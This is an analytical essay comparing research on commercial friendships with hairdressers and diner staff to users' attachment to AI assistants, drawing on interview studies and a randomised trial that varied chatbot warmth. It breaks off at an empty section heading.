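# What commercial friendship research predicts about user attachment to AI assistants

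## What a commercial friendship is, and how an assistant compares

A commercial friendship is a friendship between a service provider and a client that forms within a paid service and mostly stays there. The standard example is a hairdresser and a regular client. Suppose they have met every six weeks for fifteen years, or about 130 times. They know the names of each other's children. The client has talked through a divorce and a change of job, and the hairdresser has talked about her mother's illness. Both look forward to the appointments, but they have never had dinner together, and the client pays at the end of every visit.

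Since the 1990s, consumer researchers have studied how these bonds form, how they affect loyalty and trust, and when one side takes advantage of the other. The same questions now come up about AI assistants, meaning general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer as tools for tasks, questions and advice. Some users have grown attached to an assistant, in the sense that they seek it out for its own sake and would be distressed to lose it. An assistant resembles a hairdresser in that people return to it over months and years, they tell it private things while it does something useful for them, and a business earns money from the habit. It also differs in ways that could matter a great deal. Whether the research on hairdressers predicts anything about assistants depends on what that research found and what produced the findings.

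### Friendship inside a paid service

Later researchers still use the definition of commercial friendship from *Commercial friendships* (Price and Arnould, 1999). As quoted in *Cultural norms, commercial friendship, and customer citizenship behaviour* (Osakwe, Adeola and Maduku, 2025), it requires regular, continuing interaction and "some form of mutual dependence". A client who sees a different stylist each time has no commercial friendship with any of them, however nice they are. The dependence is mutual when the client needs a hairdresser who knows how her hair behaves and remembers the perm that went wrong, and the hairdresser needs clients to fill the appointment book.

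Price and Arnould ran five studies of clients and providers, using statistics and qualitative material. *The Role of Emotional Relational Behaviors on Interpersonal Consumer Service Loyalty*, Njoku's 2009 dissertation on salon customers, lists hair care as their setting. Price and Arnould built a scale to measure the degree of commercial friendship and compare it with other things about the client. Friendship was associated with satisfaction, strong loyalty to the service and favourable word of mouth.

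The link also seems to hold outside the salon, in a business that has little in common with hairdressing except regular customers. Osakwe and colleagues surveyed 414 people about spaza shops, the small informal grocers found in South African townships. Customers who scored higher on commercial friendship also reported recommending the shop more, giving it more feedback, tolerating more mistakes and dismissing more bad news about it. All of these measures came from the customers' own questionnaire answers, so people who simply liked the shopkeeper may have given higher ratings throughout.

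In Price and Arnould's qualitative material, friendship, satisfaction and loyalty arose in different orders in different cases, for both providers and clients. This doesn't support the idea that befriending clients will reliably bring them back. One client might pick a salon because it is near the office, keep going out of habit, and notice some years later that she has made a friend. Another might like the hairdresser from the first visit and forgive a run of mediocre haircuts. A correlation between friendship and loyalty could come from either pattern. Assistant users are probably more like the first client, since most people presumably open an assistant to get something done. Any attachment would then build on usefulness and habit.

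### What friends expect and what customers expect

Price and Arnould also found that a tension between instrumental and expressive goals limits how far these friendships go. An instrumental goal is wanting something out of a relationship, such as money or a haircut, and an expressive goal is valuing the relationship for itself. A hairdresser may be fond of her client but still need the chair free for the next appointment. Grayson (2007), in *Friendship versus Business in Marketing Relationships*, traced the tension to conflicting expectations. People expect a true friend not to be after money or status, but a business partner is by definition partly after those things.

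Social psychologists distinguish between exchange and communal norms, a distinction that goes back to Margaret Clark and Judson Mills. Under exchange norms, a person who gives a benefit expects payment or something comparable in return. Under communal norms, people look after each other's needs without keeping track of what they are owed. A salon customer has to pay, but offering to pay a friend for listening would be insulting. According to an account from BI Norwegian Business School, Marit Anti used interviews and experiments to study commercial friendship and places it on a scale between the two. Customers at the business end look after their own interests and expect the company to do the same. Customers at the friendship end expect care without an agenda, and they can expect this of a company too.

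Ingram and Zou's *Business Friendships* looks at friendships among competitors, suppliers and colleagues. It draws on the sociologist Allan Silver for one explanation of why mixing friendship and business bothers people. Before there were markets, people had to get the necessities of life through personal ties, so they chose allies partly for their usefulness. Once they could buy from strangers, friendship became the part of life where usefulness was not supposed to count. Friendliness from someone who is selling something threatens that separation.

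The discomfort makes these friendships hard to measure, because people are reluctant to call them friendships. Ingram and Zou describe a hotel manager who denied being friends with a competitor, James, although James had claimed the friendship. After taking a phone call during the interview, the manager announced that James's wife had just had a baby and that they were all going out for drinks and cigars. Ingram and Zou prefer to ask people whom they like or would do a favour for, rather than whom they consider a friend. It seems wise to be similarly cautious about taking users at their word when they insist that ChatGPT is only a tool.

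Some scholars think money need not spoil a friendship. Frida Kerner Furman, whose 1997 book is about older women in a beauty salon, thought salon friendships were neither better nor worse than others, only limited to one place and time. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer, whose work Ingram and Zou discuss, argues that people combine money and friendship by matching the payment to the relationship. A client who tips more at Christmas, or a hairdresser who trims a fringe for free between appointments, is probably doing something like this.

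Payment is less visible with an assistant. The user pays a monthly subscription or nothing at all, with no charge after each conversation. The assistant has no personal expenses, answers at any hour, and doesn't keep track of favours. This looks a lot like communal norms, but the user still has an exchange relationship with the company. In interviews for *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), participants wondered how a company's financial incentives would work inside a friendship between a person and a conversational agent.

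*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, a 2025 paper, examines whether the norms of human relationships carry over to relationships with AI, given how different the parties are. It argues that the type of relationship people have with an AI often influences which norms they apply. Someone who regards an assistant as a friend may take a price rise personally, while someone who regards it as a tool presumably will not. Assistants could also help to answer a question that the salon research leaves open, which is whether the tension between friendship and business comes from seeing money change hands or from knowing that the other side has a commercial interest. If it comes from seeing the payment, assistant users should feel less of it than salon clients do. If it comes from knowing about the interest, they should feel it as soon as they think about the company.

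### Where an assistant fits

In the 1990s, Barbara Gutek, a psychologist who studied service work, distinguished service relationships from service encounters. In a service relationship, the same person serves the customer each time, and both expect to meet again. In a service encounter, whoever is free serves the customer, and neither expects another meeting. Gutek used the term pseudo-relationship for cases where a customer keeps returning to one firm but meets different staff, as most people do with a bank or an airline. The firm may have a record of every transaction, but no employee remembers the customer.

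When someone without an account asks an assistant a single question, that is a service encounter. A regular user's experience looks much more like a service relationship, because the assistant keeps the same name and manner and, where the product stores them, details from earlier conversations. The underlying arrangement is closer to a pseudo-relationship, since one company runs every copy, the same system is answering many other people at that moment, and the company can change it at any time. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) covers cases in which a provider changed how its AI behaved across millions of continuing conversations without notice. Users met a different conversational partner overnight and could do nothing about it from inside the conversation. Hairdressers also change and quit, but a salon owner cannot rewrite a hairdresser's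 personality for all her clients at once.

An assistant is something like a pseudo-relationship in which all the staff look the same to the customer and share the same notes. That may be enough to make it feel like a relationship, but it may not be enough to make it a friendship, at least on Ingram and Zou's definition, which requires that the bond depend on these particular people and would not survive replacing one of them. Researchers can observe whether users regard a particular model as irreplaceable, because companies do replace models.

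Coulter and Ligas (2004), in *A typology of customer‐service provider relationships*, surveyed customers in healthcare, financial services, hair care and car repair, and sorted their relationships with providers into professional relationships, casual acquaintances, personal acquaintances and friendships. The types differed in how attached the customer felt to a particular provider, whether she asked the provider for personal advice, and whether the two socialised outside the service.

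Asking for personal advice is a useful marker in a salon because a client needs some trust before she asks her hairdresser whether to leave her husband. Giving personal advice is part of what assistants are for, so a user can ask for it on the first day without any warmth. Socialising outside the service has no clear meaning for an assistant, because it is on the user's phone and no physical setting limits the relationship as the salon does. That leaves attachment as the only one of the three markers that works roughly the same way for assistants as for people.

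Coulter and Ligas also found that the mix of relationship types varied with the service. This complicates any claim that users have one type of relationship with an assistant, since it may stand in for a mechanic, a doctor and a bank adviser in the same afternoon. One person could easily have a professional relationship with it about spreadsheets and a warmer one at night.

Njoku describes an older scheme, from 1995 papers by Price and co-workers, that ranks service encounters by their length, their emotional content and the physical closeness of the two parties. Brief, unemotional, public encounters are at one end. Long, emotional, close ones are at the other, and Price and co-workers compared these to a meeting between friends. They studied river-rafting trips, but hair care belongs at the same end. A conversation with an assistant can be as long as the user wants and as emotional as one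 in a salon, but it involves no physical closeness. The salon studies can't show whether length and emotion are enough without physical closeness, because every haircut involves all three.

### How many people use assistants for company

Companion apps, of which Replika is the best known, are chatbots marketed as friends or partners, and they are a separate product from assistants. The distinction blurs in use, because people get emotional support from assistants and practical information from companions, and the two increasingly run on the same underlying software. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) therefore distinguishes them by purpose and defines a companion as a system that somebody has set up for the sake of a relationship. By that definition, ChatGPT remains an assistant even for a user who confides in it every night. That is the case of interest here, and it resembles a client's friendship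 with a hairdresser, whose salon was also set up for another purpose.

In the 2019 interviews, people consistently saw conversational agents as tools, and one participant said "you're not gonna make friends with a machine". In *Digital Companionship* (2025), which compared users of Replika and ChatGPT, a 35-year-old man said he was "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person" although he knew it was an AI, and a 25-year-old woman placed it "in-between" a tool and a human being. These quotations come from a few interviewees, and the systems improved enormously between the two studies, so the contrast shows only that some people could now think of an assistant as more than a tool.

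The best figures on how many people turn to AI for company come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). It reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census, taken before a month-long trial of chatbots of varying warmth. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI at least once for company, a chat or comfort, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% and dedicated companion products for 5%. If both are shares of that 33%, which is the natural reading, then about 22% of adults had turned to a general-purpose system for company or support, and fewer than 2% to a companion app.

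Those figures are probably a little high. Everyone in the sample had agreed to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month, which people who dislike chatbots tend not to do, and matching the sample to the census on traits such as age doesn't correct for that. The category is also broad, and only the weekly and daily figures distinguish a nightly habit from a single conversation after a bad day. The 8% and the 4% are the most relevant to attachment, because a commercial friendship needs regular contact.

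The odds of having sought this kind of conversation fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were a little under half of a 20-year-old's. Heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have sought it. This could mean that attachment grows out of habit, but it is equally consistent with lonely people using AI more for everything. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports that put the use of AI companions among American teenagers as high as 70%. That figure is not directly comparable with the 5%, because the two concern different age groups in different countries, and much depends on what a survey counts as a companion.

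Assistants have been behaving more like companions, though their makers still offer them as tools. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning displays of personality and feeling, self-disclosure, and signs of interest in a continuing bond. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Another AI model did the scoring against a rubric, so the exact rate should be treated with some caution, but the upward trend is clear.

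### Carrying a finding from the salon to the chat window

*Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) shows why we can't assume that findings about hairdressers all apply to assistants, or that none do. Friendly small talk probably helps a hairdresser's business, but according to the paper's subtitle, relational talk from an AI "backfires in commercial interactions". In the version of the experiment without small talk, participants imagined asking a company's live chat about an order that they had placed a week earlier and not yet received. An AI marketing representative looked up the order and told them it would come within two business days. This is a service encounter in Gutek's sense, because the customer has no history with the representative and no reason to expect another meeting. It therefore lacks the regular contact that Price and Arnould's definition requires. The result is evidence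 against small talk from customer-service bots, but we can learn little from it about someone who has talked to the same assistant every evening for a year.

A sensible way to apply a finding about commercial friendships to assistants is to identify the condition that produces it, ask whether an assistant meets that condition, and then look at data on actual users. Mutual dependence is one such condition. A hairdresser depends on her regulars, so she squeezes one in on a Saturday and thinks twice before saying something that might drive the client away. An assistant doesn't depend on anyone, and the company behind it depends on its users collectively but would not notice losing one. The effects of the hairdresser's dependence should therefore be absent in an assistant or come from somewhere else, such as its training. But users can come to rely on an assistant at least as heavily as on a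 hairdresser, so the effects of the client's dependence could carry over more or less intact.

Users will sometimes show the pattern found in human commercial friendships even though the condition behind it is missing. That would suggest that, among people too, the pattern depends on believing the condition holds. There are already hints of this. One participant in *Digital Companionship* wondered, "What are my ethical obligations as a partner in the relationship?", which people ask about someone who could be let down.

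## How repeated service turns into friendship

Most clients go to a salon for their hair, and any friendship with the stylist develops later. If something similar happens with AI assistants, ordinary use of ChatGPT or Claude should involve some counterpart to the steps that lead to friendship in a salon, and people who go through those steps should become attached whether or not they wanted company.

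### What happens in the chair

Harness, Jamie and McMurray (2020), in *'They've Been with Me the Whole Journey'*, studied how repeated service turns into friendship in seven small independent salons in North East England between 2016 and 2018. They interviewed 17 hairdressers with five months to 35 years of experience, and one of the researchers spent about 75 hours in a single salon watching stylists and clients.

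A woman having a full colour or a perm could be in the salon for three hours, though the men observed in the study came in for dry cuts that usually took half an hour at most. Stylist and client discussed hair at the start, and after that mainly when the stylist checked that the client was happy. For the rest of the appointment they were at very close quarters with nothing in particular to talk about.

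What stylists and clients talked about depended on how often they had met. New clients mostly talked about their hair, and so did the clients of junior stylists. Regulars continued the conversation from their last visit. Charlotte, a stylist for 17 years, compared her dealings with clients to a comic strip that grows by a frame at each visit. After enough visits, a stylist knows who is ill, who is getting married and what mood to expect, and she adapts her conversation to the client.

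As clients and stylists become familiar, they begin to confide in each other. A weekly client whom the researchers call Mrs N hardly mentioned her hair. She talked about money, her own ailments in graphic detail, and her husband's decline in a care home. Her stylist could do very little about these problems, but listened. Sometimes stylists confided in their clients. Jane, a salon owner who was about to remarry, had kept the same clients through a marriage and a divorce, and described them as "like a therapy to me".

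Regulars also got favours, such as appointments out of hours, discounts and free samples. When one client who wanted to leave waved her car keys, the owner excused himself from another client and reversed her car out of its space. Harness and colleagues point out that these favours make commercial sense for a small salon that depends on repeat custom. Only stylists with several years' experience offered them.

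Over time, stylists seem to get better with people in general and also get to know individual clients, and the interviews don't really separate the two. Laura, a trainee, had been "really shy" when she started a year earlier, and Tracey, two years in, was still nervous about the visit of a career-driven solicitor. Getting to know a client starts from nothing with each new one. An assistant can talk fluently to a solicitor or a pensioner from the first day, but it never gets to know either of them unless the product stores earlier conversations.

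All 17 interviewees cut hair for a living, so much of the evidence about clients' feelings comes from people with some reason to believe their clients are fond of them. Harness and colleagues also left out chain salons, partly because they expected weaker relationships there. Their account explains well how friendships form, but it can't show how often they do.

Njoku surveyed 191 clients who belonged to a professional business organisation, about four-fifths of them women. She had expected five kinds of behaviour to produce friendship-like relationships, but the clients' answers did not fit those groups, so she regrouped the survey items statistically into three. Customer care means giving the client special, personal attention and tailored treatment. Personable behaviour means being pleasant, courteous and polite. Social communication means that client and stylist talk about personal matters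 and that the stylist invites such talk.

She then estimated how strongly each behaviour was associated with the client's opinion of the service, holding the other two constant. The estimate was 0.67 for care, 0.34 for personable behaviour and −0.01 for social communication, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clients with a higher opinion of the service were more satisfied and had more emotional trust, meaning that they felt able to talk freely and share their problems. Satisfaction and emotional trust each predicted loyalty. On these figures, a salon owner with little money for training would do best to spend it on attentiveness.

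Personal talk may still matter. The outcome was service quality, and Njoku notes that such talk might directly increase satisfaction or trust, which she did not test. Clients who reported more personal talk also reported more care (the correlation was 0.58), so the estimated effect of care may include some of the effect of talk. She also tested the three groupings on the same 191 people whose answers had suggested them, and a model nearly always fits the data that produced it better than new data.

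I think Njoku and Harness together suggest that confiding is more a result of a good service relationship than a cause of it. People tell their troubles to someone who has looked after them well for a long time, as Mrs N did. A survey taken at one moment can't establish which came first, though. Njoku compared clients who had used the same stylist once or twice in six months with clients who had gone four times or more, and found no significant difference in how the three behaviours worked. Her sample was too small to compare new clients with long-standing ones, which would have been more interesting.

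### What this predicts for assistants

If attachment to an assistant develops the way friendship does in a salon, it should grow out of competent, repeated, personal help, in people who weren't looking for company. Most of the steps from service to friendship in a salon have a counterpart in the use of an assistant. Conversations with an assistant can be as long and emotional as those in a salon, and they can easily be more frequent. A client who goes every six weeks sees her stylist about nine times a year, while a daily user of ChatGPT has that many conversations in less than two weeks.

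Other steps apply poorly to AI assistants. An assistant gives nothing up by answering at three in the morning, so the answer is hard to count as a favour. When a user confides in it about a divorce, it has no comparable experience to share in return. Tailored talk depends on memory, so users should grow more attached to assistants that remember them. If Njoku's ranking holds, the quality of the help should matter more than charm.

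*AI-RP* (Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann, 2026) describes the growth of a relationship with a chatbot as a sequence. The chatbot's features, such as humour, emojis and the certainty of a reply, lead the user to perceive it as a social partner. That perception shapes how the user talks to it, and the talk produces attachment, depending on its breadth, depth, frequency and quality. The paper includes people who use a general-purpose chatbot socially without having intended to. Usefulness is not one of the steps, so this account suggests that a chatty but mediocre assistant should win more affection than a curt but excellent one, the opposite of what the salon account suggests.

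### Attachments that began with a task

*Digital Companionship* studied 202 people who had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The 101 ChatGPT users ranked assistant, tool and advisor highest among 16 possible roles for it, with friend eleventh and partner last. The 101 Replika users put friend first. The two groups trusted their chatbot's performance about equally, but the ChatGPT users were much less inclined to trust it enough to admit their worst mistakes. Hours of competent help every week had left most of them feeling towards ChatGPT roughly as people do towards a good dentist, with a good deal of gratitude and not much love.

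The 30 interviews included exceptions. Of the 15 ChatGPT users, 13 treated it mainly as a productivity tool, but about a third had also found some emotional resonance in it or come to use it as a confidant. A 37-year-old man started asking it general medical questions after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and he eventually confided in it about how he was coping. This is very close to the salon pattern, since he repeatedly received competent help on a subject that frightened him. A 23-year-old engineering student fits the pattern less well. He began confiding in ChatGPT because he had moved to a new city and was lonely, so he was in a sense looking for company, even if he went to a tool to find it. He doubted that it was alive but said that deleting the app would feel like "killing it".

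Heavy reliance can also develop without affection. A 32-year-old woman first used ChatGPT for academic support, then for everything, and felt "lazy" and unable to think for herself. She responded by monitoring her young son's use of it. Many of the other ChatGPT users deliberately kept their distance, some because they feared becoming emotionally dependent. A third of 15 people is only five, and the interviewees had volunteered, so these cases are better evidence that the path exists than of how many people take it.

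The closest thing to a count comes from people who are already attached. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI, using an AI model to label each post. Unintended beginnings outnumbered deliberate ones, at 10.2% against 6.5% (about 150 posts against 100), and 6.6% of posts involved a start in productivity use. This fits the salon account, but the gap is not large, and most posts apparently gave no clear account of how the relationship began. A second AI model agreed only moderately with the first one's labels across the whole analysis. The sample also favours good stories, because top-ranked posts are the ones members liked, and an unintended beginning makes a better story than a deliberate one.

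A forum like this also selects for people who are already attached. Its members can describe how that happened, but not how many people who ask ChatGPT about spreadsheets become attached to it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* has the same limitation, because Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 young Chinese adults with an emotional bond to an AI and excluded anyone whose use was purely practical. Their interviews do show that such a bond can form without a companion product. The interviewees' two most-used systems were Doubao and DeepSeek, both general-purpose assistants, ahead of the companion app Talkie, and 35 of the 52 described the relationship as romantic.

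Users can also become attached to an AI without inventing a character for it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real-world use of AI models, reports that the vast majority of attachment was to the AI as users found it, and a smaller share was to personas they had created with names and backstories. Attached users most often treated the AI as a substitute for a therapist. Salon clients likewise get attached to the stylist they happen to have, and stylists in the North East interviews described themselves as half therapist.

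Research on users of companion chatbots also gives some support to the idea that people slide into companionship. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, yet 46.8% of the remaining users used companionship terms to describe their relationship with it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who joins a companion service for fun has already picked a product that offers a companion.

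In the posts covered by *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT, users were already writing about therapy and emotional attachment in March 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Such posts became far more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was both more capable and more conversational than its predecessors, so either its usefulness or its charm could explain the increase. Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both, so it seems that most people who talk to ChatGPT about their troubles don't write about it as a companion.

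### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

None of this can show what causes attachment, because people chose their own chatbots and habits. Kirk and colleagues ran randomised trials in which they controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers to produce its reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at a chosen layer. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly, personal reply with a detached one. They added the vector to make the model warmer, subtracted it to make the model colder, and added half of it for a half-strength adjustment.

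Warmth here means the relationship-seeking behaviour described earlier, including humour and claims to have had personal experiences. The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked the model to change its manner, instructed models mostly complied, while the steered model barely changed. The researchers used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights are public, in five versions ranging from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (warmest).

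The main trial enrolled the 2,028 UK adults whose survey answers about seeking company from AI were described earlier, and 1,996 of them had at least one session. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five versions, a type of topic (their own emotional and personal life or UK policy), and a model that either had notes on their earlier conversations or started afresh each day. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

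The table shows the main effects of warmth in the four-week trial, in points on 100-point scales. "Warm" refers to the two versions above zero and "cold" to the two below.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no real difference) | Steady |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
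| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Showed no clear change after the first week |

Several results fit the salon prediction. Separation distress rose in every condition, including among people who had spent the month discussing policy with a cold version of the AI. Participants had signed up for a paid study, and most had not used AI for company in the previous year. They also found the cold versions slightly more engaging with each session, much as a client might come to like a brusque hairdresser who cuts well.

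At the end of both trials, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After a month of use, 44% chose to say goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had met the AI once. People who had used a warm version for a month also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship, while a single session had no such effect. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the comparison of goodbyes is less reliable than the comparisons within each trial.

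Goodbyes are also a slightly odd measure of fondness, since some people evidently say goodbye to be polite. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but many also did so to the coldest, so warm and cold versions did not differ on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the others.

The salon account's claim about helpfulness fits the trial's results badly. Warm versions were no more helpful than cold ones but still produced more attachment on every rating. In Njoku's salons, care counted for about twice as much as pleasantness, whereas in the trial a kind of pleasantness made a difference by itself, as one would expect from Rupprechter and colleagues' sequence. But the trial never varied competence. All five versions were the same model, and steering changed its scores very little on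 most standard tests of ability. Nobody spent a month with a version that kept getting things wrong, or with one that solved a real problem at work. The trial shows that warmth adds attachment at a given level of usefulness, but it leaves open whether usefulness adds attachment at a given level of warmth, as the salon account predicts.

Liking, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI company in future all peaked at a warmth level of about +0.5, and the warmest version scored lower. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A simpler comparison would be a stylist who greets a new client as her dearest friend. The personable behaviour Njoku studied was courtesy, a fairly mild form of warmth.

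### Memory, confidences and fading appeal

Memory mostly didn't matter, though it should have if tailored talk is one of the steps towards friendship. It had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, and it moved them only 3 points towards seeing it as a friend. People did notice the memory, rating how much the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Part of the explanation may be that people mistake warmth for memory. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with warm versions thought it considerably more personalised than those with cold versions did.

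The short trial probably also explains part of the result. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to between about an hour and a half and three and a half hours. That is roughly the length of one perm, after which a stylist doesn't know much about a client either. Chen and colleagues' interviewees had longer-standing bonds, and 33 of the 52 described bad reactions when the AI became unavailable or lost its memory. About half described losing their shared history as something like grief. Memory may matter more for keeping a bond than for starting one, but a month is too short to tell.

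Talking about feelings had a larger effect. People who discussed their own lives relied on the AI more than people who discussed policy, by 8.6 points, and were 6.7 points more comfortable telling it personal things. Both gaps widened over the month. They also rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. This fits Njoku's result fairly well, since personal talk can deepen the bond without improving anyone's opinion of the service.

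With a chatbot, though, people will apparently disclose personal things before they have any relationship with it. Clients in the North East salons confided in stylists they had come to trust, and that took time. Amy, a trainee of five months, accepted that "you can't expect people to trust you straight away". In the trial, comfort with disclosing personal things averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, while the other signs of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. Views of what the AI was also settled within about a week. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 110 users of AI companions who talked to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their view of it was converging on their view of their own companion. They already had expectations from those companions, so the result may reflect how easily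 an existing bond transfers more than how fast a new one forms.

In the trial, the warm versions of the AI became less appealing while people's attachment to them rose, which is the result least like a salon friendship. Kirk and colleagues describe this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They accept that novelty also wears off in good human relationships, but there a deeper understanding usually replaces it, whereas people in the trial felt less understood as the weeks went by.

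Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some of the sadness may have been about the end of an easy job at £12 an hour. This weakens the claim that attachment grew steadily, although the job ended for users of every version, so it can't explain why warm versions produced more distress. The researchers were also paying people to come back. Clients who enjoy a hairdresser a little less each time eventually go elsewhere, so those who remain after ten years are the ones for whom the appeal lasted. Bored users of an assistant can also drift away, but participants in a paid trial have a reason to stay.

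Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether each person's ratings of liking and separation distress sloped up or down. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%, while for 14% liking rose and distress fell. The remaining 23% missed the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They would expect one more person to show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of policy with a cold one. Because a small change could be enough to put someone in this group, the 23% is not a rate of addiction.

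Warm versions of the AI lifted people's mood a little right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who talked about their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy. The comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy talkers had improved and the others had stayed where they were, so emotional talk may have failed to help people rather than harmed them. In the salon research, Harness and colleagues saw clients find relief in talking, but they did not measure whether anyone was better off a month later.

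Commercial models were already close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. Among the 100 models that Kirk and colleagues scored, the median 2025 release matched a setting of +0.28 on their scale, and attachment peaked at about +0.5. Scores were rising by about a point a year, and a full unit of steering was worth about 2.4 points in the researchers' tests. At that rate, the typical model would have reached the peak in six or seven months. The yearly rise and the steering effect were measured by different AI graders, so this estimate is rough, but unless the makers have changed course, a typical assistant released in 2026 is about as warm as the version that people in the trial found hardest to leave.

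## What lies behind the provider's warmth

Being pleasant to clients is part of a hairdresser's job, and it takes effort. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this effort emotional labour in *The Managed Heart*, a 1983 book about flight attendants and bill collectors. A worker does emotional labour when she manages her feelings, or how they appear, because her job requires it. In surface acting she changes only what the customer sees, for instance by smiling at a rude passenger while privately fuming. In deep acting she works on the feeling itself. Airline trainers encouraged flight attendants to think of the cabin as their living room and the passengers as guests, so that smiling would come more easily.

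Deep acting makes it hard to sort real friendliness from fake. A stylist who has spent ten years trying to take an interest in a client's grandchildren may well be interested in them by now. The circumstances in which stylists make that effort are easier to study.

### How stylists earn their living

In a study of hairstylists published in 2010, the sociologist Rachel Cohen surveyed salons and interviewed 32 owner-operators, who run a salon and also cut hair in it, and 15 stylists paid by the hour. Owner-operators depend on repeat custom, while an hourly-paid stylist earns the same that week whether or not a client comes back. The owners did more favours for clients, believed more in the friendship and were hurt when clients left. The hourly staff kept their distance. Cohen concluded that how a provider earns her money shapes the friendship.

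The owners' hurt suggests that they aren't just faking affection for profit, since someone who was only pretending would mind little besides the lost income. More likely, owners put effort into regulars because they depend on them, and real fondness follows from the effort. In Hochschild's terms, the owners seem closer to deep acting and the hourly staff to surface acting.

Pay may not be the whole explanation. Owners have usually been cutting hair for longer and have known some of their clients for longer. In the North East salons that Harness and colleagues studied, only stylists with several years' experience offered favours, which could reflect experience as much as ownership. People who like chatting to clients may also be keener to open a salon. Interviews with 47 stylists can't really separate these explanations.

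### What the regulars gave the diner

Customers can also support the business. Rosenbaum, a marketing researcher, found a good deal of this support at Kappy's, a diner in a Chicago suburb where his mother had become a regular after his father's death. He interviewed 44 customers and 12 employees and owners. Some customers only wanted lunch, while others came mainly to see their friends. A third group, mostly retired widows and widowers who lived alone, came two or three times a day and described the diner as a second home. The owner estimated that people who came at least five times a week brought in 50 to 60% of the business.

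The staff did more for these regulars than serve food. George kissed them hello and put brass plates with their names on their usual booths. When ice sealed one widow's car doors, she rang the diner, and the morning manager told her what to do. Another regular felt lost when Kappy's closed for Christmas, so George invited her to his house for dinner, and she went. *Finding Community My Marketing Eureka Moment* (Rosenbaum, 2025) reports that regulars phoned ahead when they were going to miss a meal, because otherwise the owner would ring to check that they were all right.

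The regulars gave things back to the staff. Several retired widowers came in before opening time and helped set up, unpaid. One woman called George her adopted son. Another left a waitress, Ruthie, a $20 tip on an $18 bill, because Ruthie had listened to her for an hour and a psychiatrist would have charged $160. (In the 2025 retelling, the bill is $16 and the therapist costs $120. Rosenbaum took notes by hand and made no recordings, so the exact figures probably don't deserve much weight.) The customer evidently saw nothing awkward in paying for an hour's sympathy and thought it was a bargain.

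Rosenbaum and others then tried to measure the support. *A Cup of Coffee with a Dash of Love* (2007) found that the more support people have lost elsewhere, the more they get in a place like this. QSR Magazine, a restaurant trade publication, reported that regulars who had suffered no major loss got about 25% of their companionship from the diner's customers and staff, compared with 30% for those who had retired or whose children had left home and 41% for the chronically ill. Chronically ill people who had also lost a spouse through death, divorce or separation got 58% of their companionship and 42% of their emotional support there.

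The diner's share of a customer's support can rise simply because her other sources shrink, so those percentages don't by themselves show that the diner did more to meet people's needs. Suppose a woman gets 25 units of companionship from the diner and 75 from everyone else. If illness and widowhood cut the 75 to 18, the diner's share rises from 25% to 58%, even though it gives her no more companionship than before. George did say that customers came more often after a spouse died, so the diner probably gave more support too. Rosenbaum also points out that he interviewed only current customers, and the diner played some positive role for all of them.

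If assistants work the same way, the people who turn to them for company should disproportionately be people who have recently lost it. The student in *Digital Companionship* who began confiding in ChatGPT after moving to a new city fits this prediction, and the father of the chronically ill boy fits it slightly less well. The salon account of attachment requires only repeated good service, not a loss. Each account could be true of different users.

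### Who lives off an assistant's warmth

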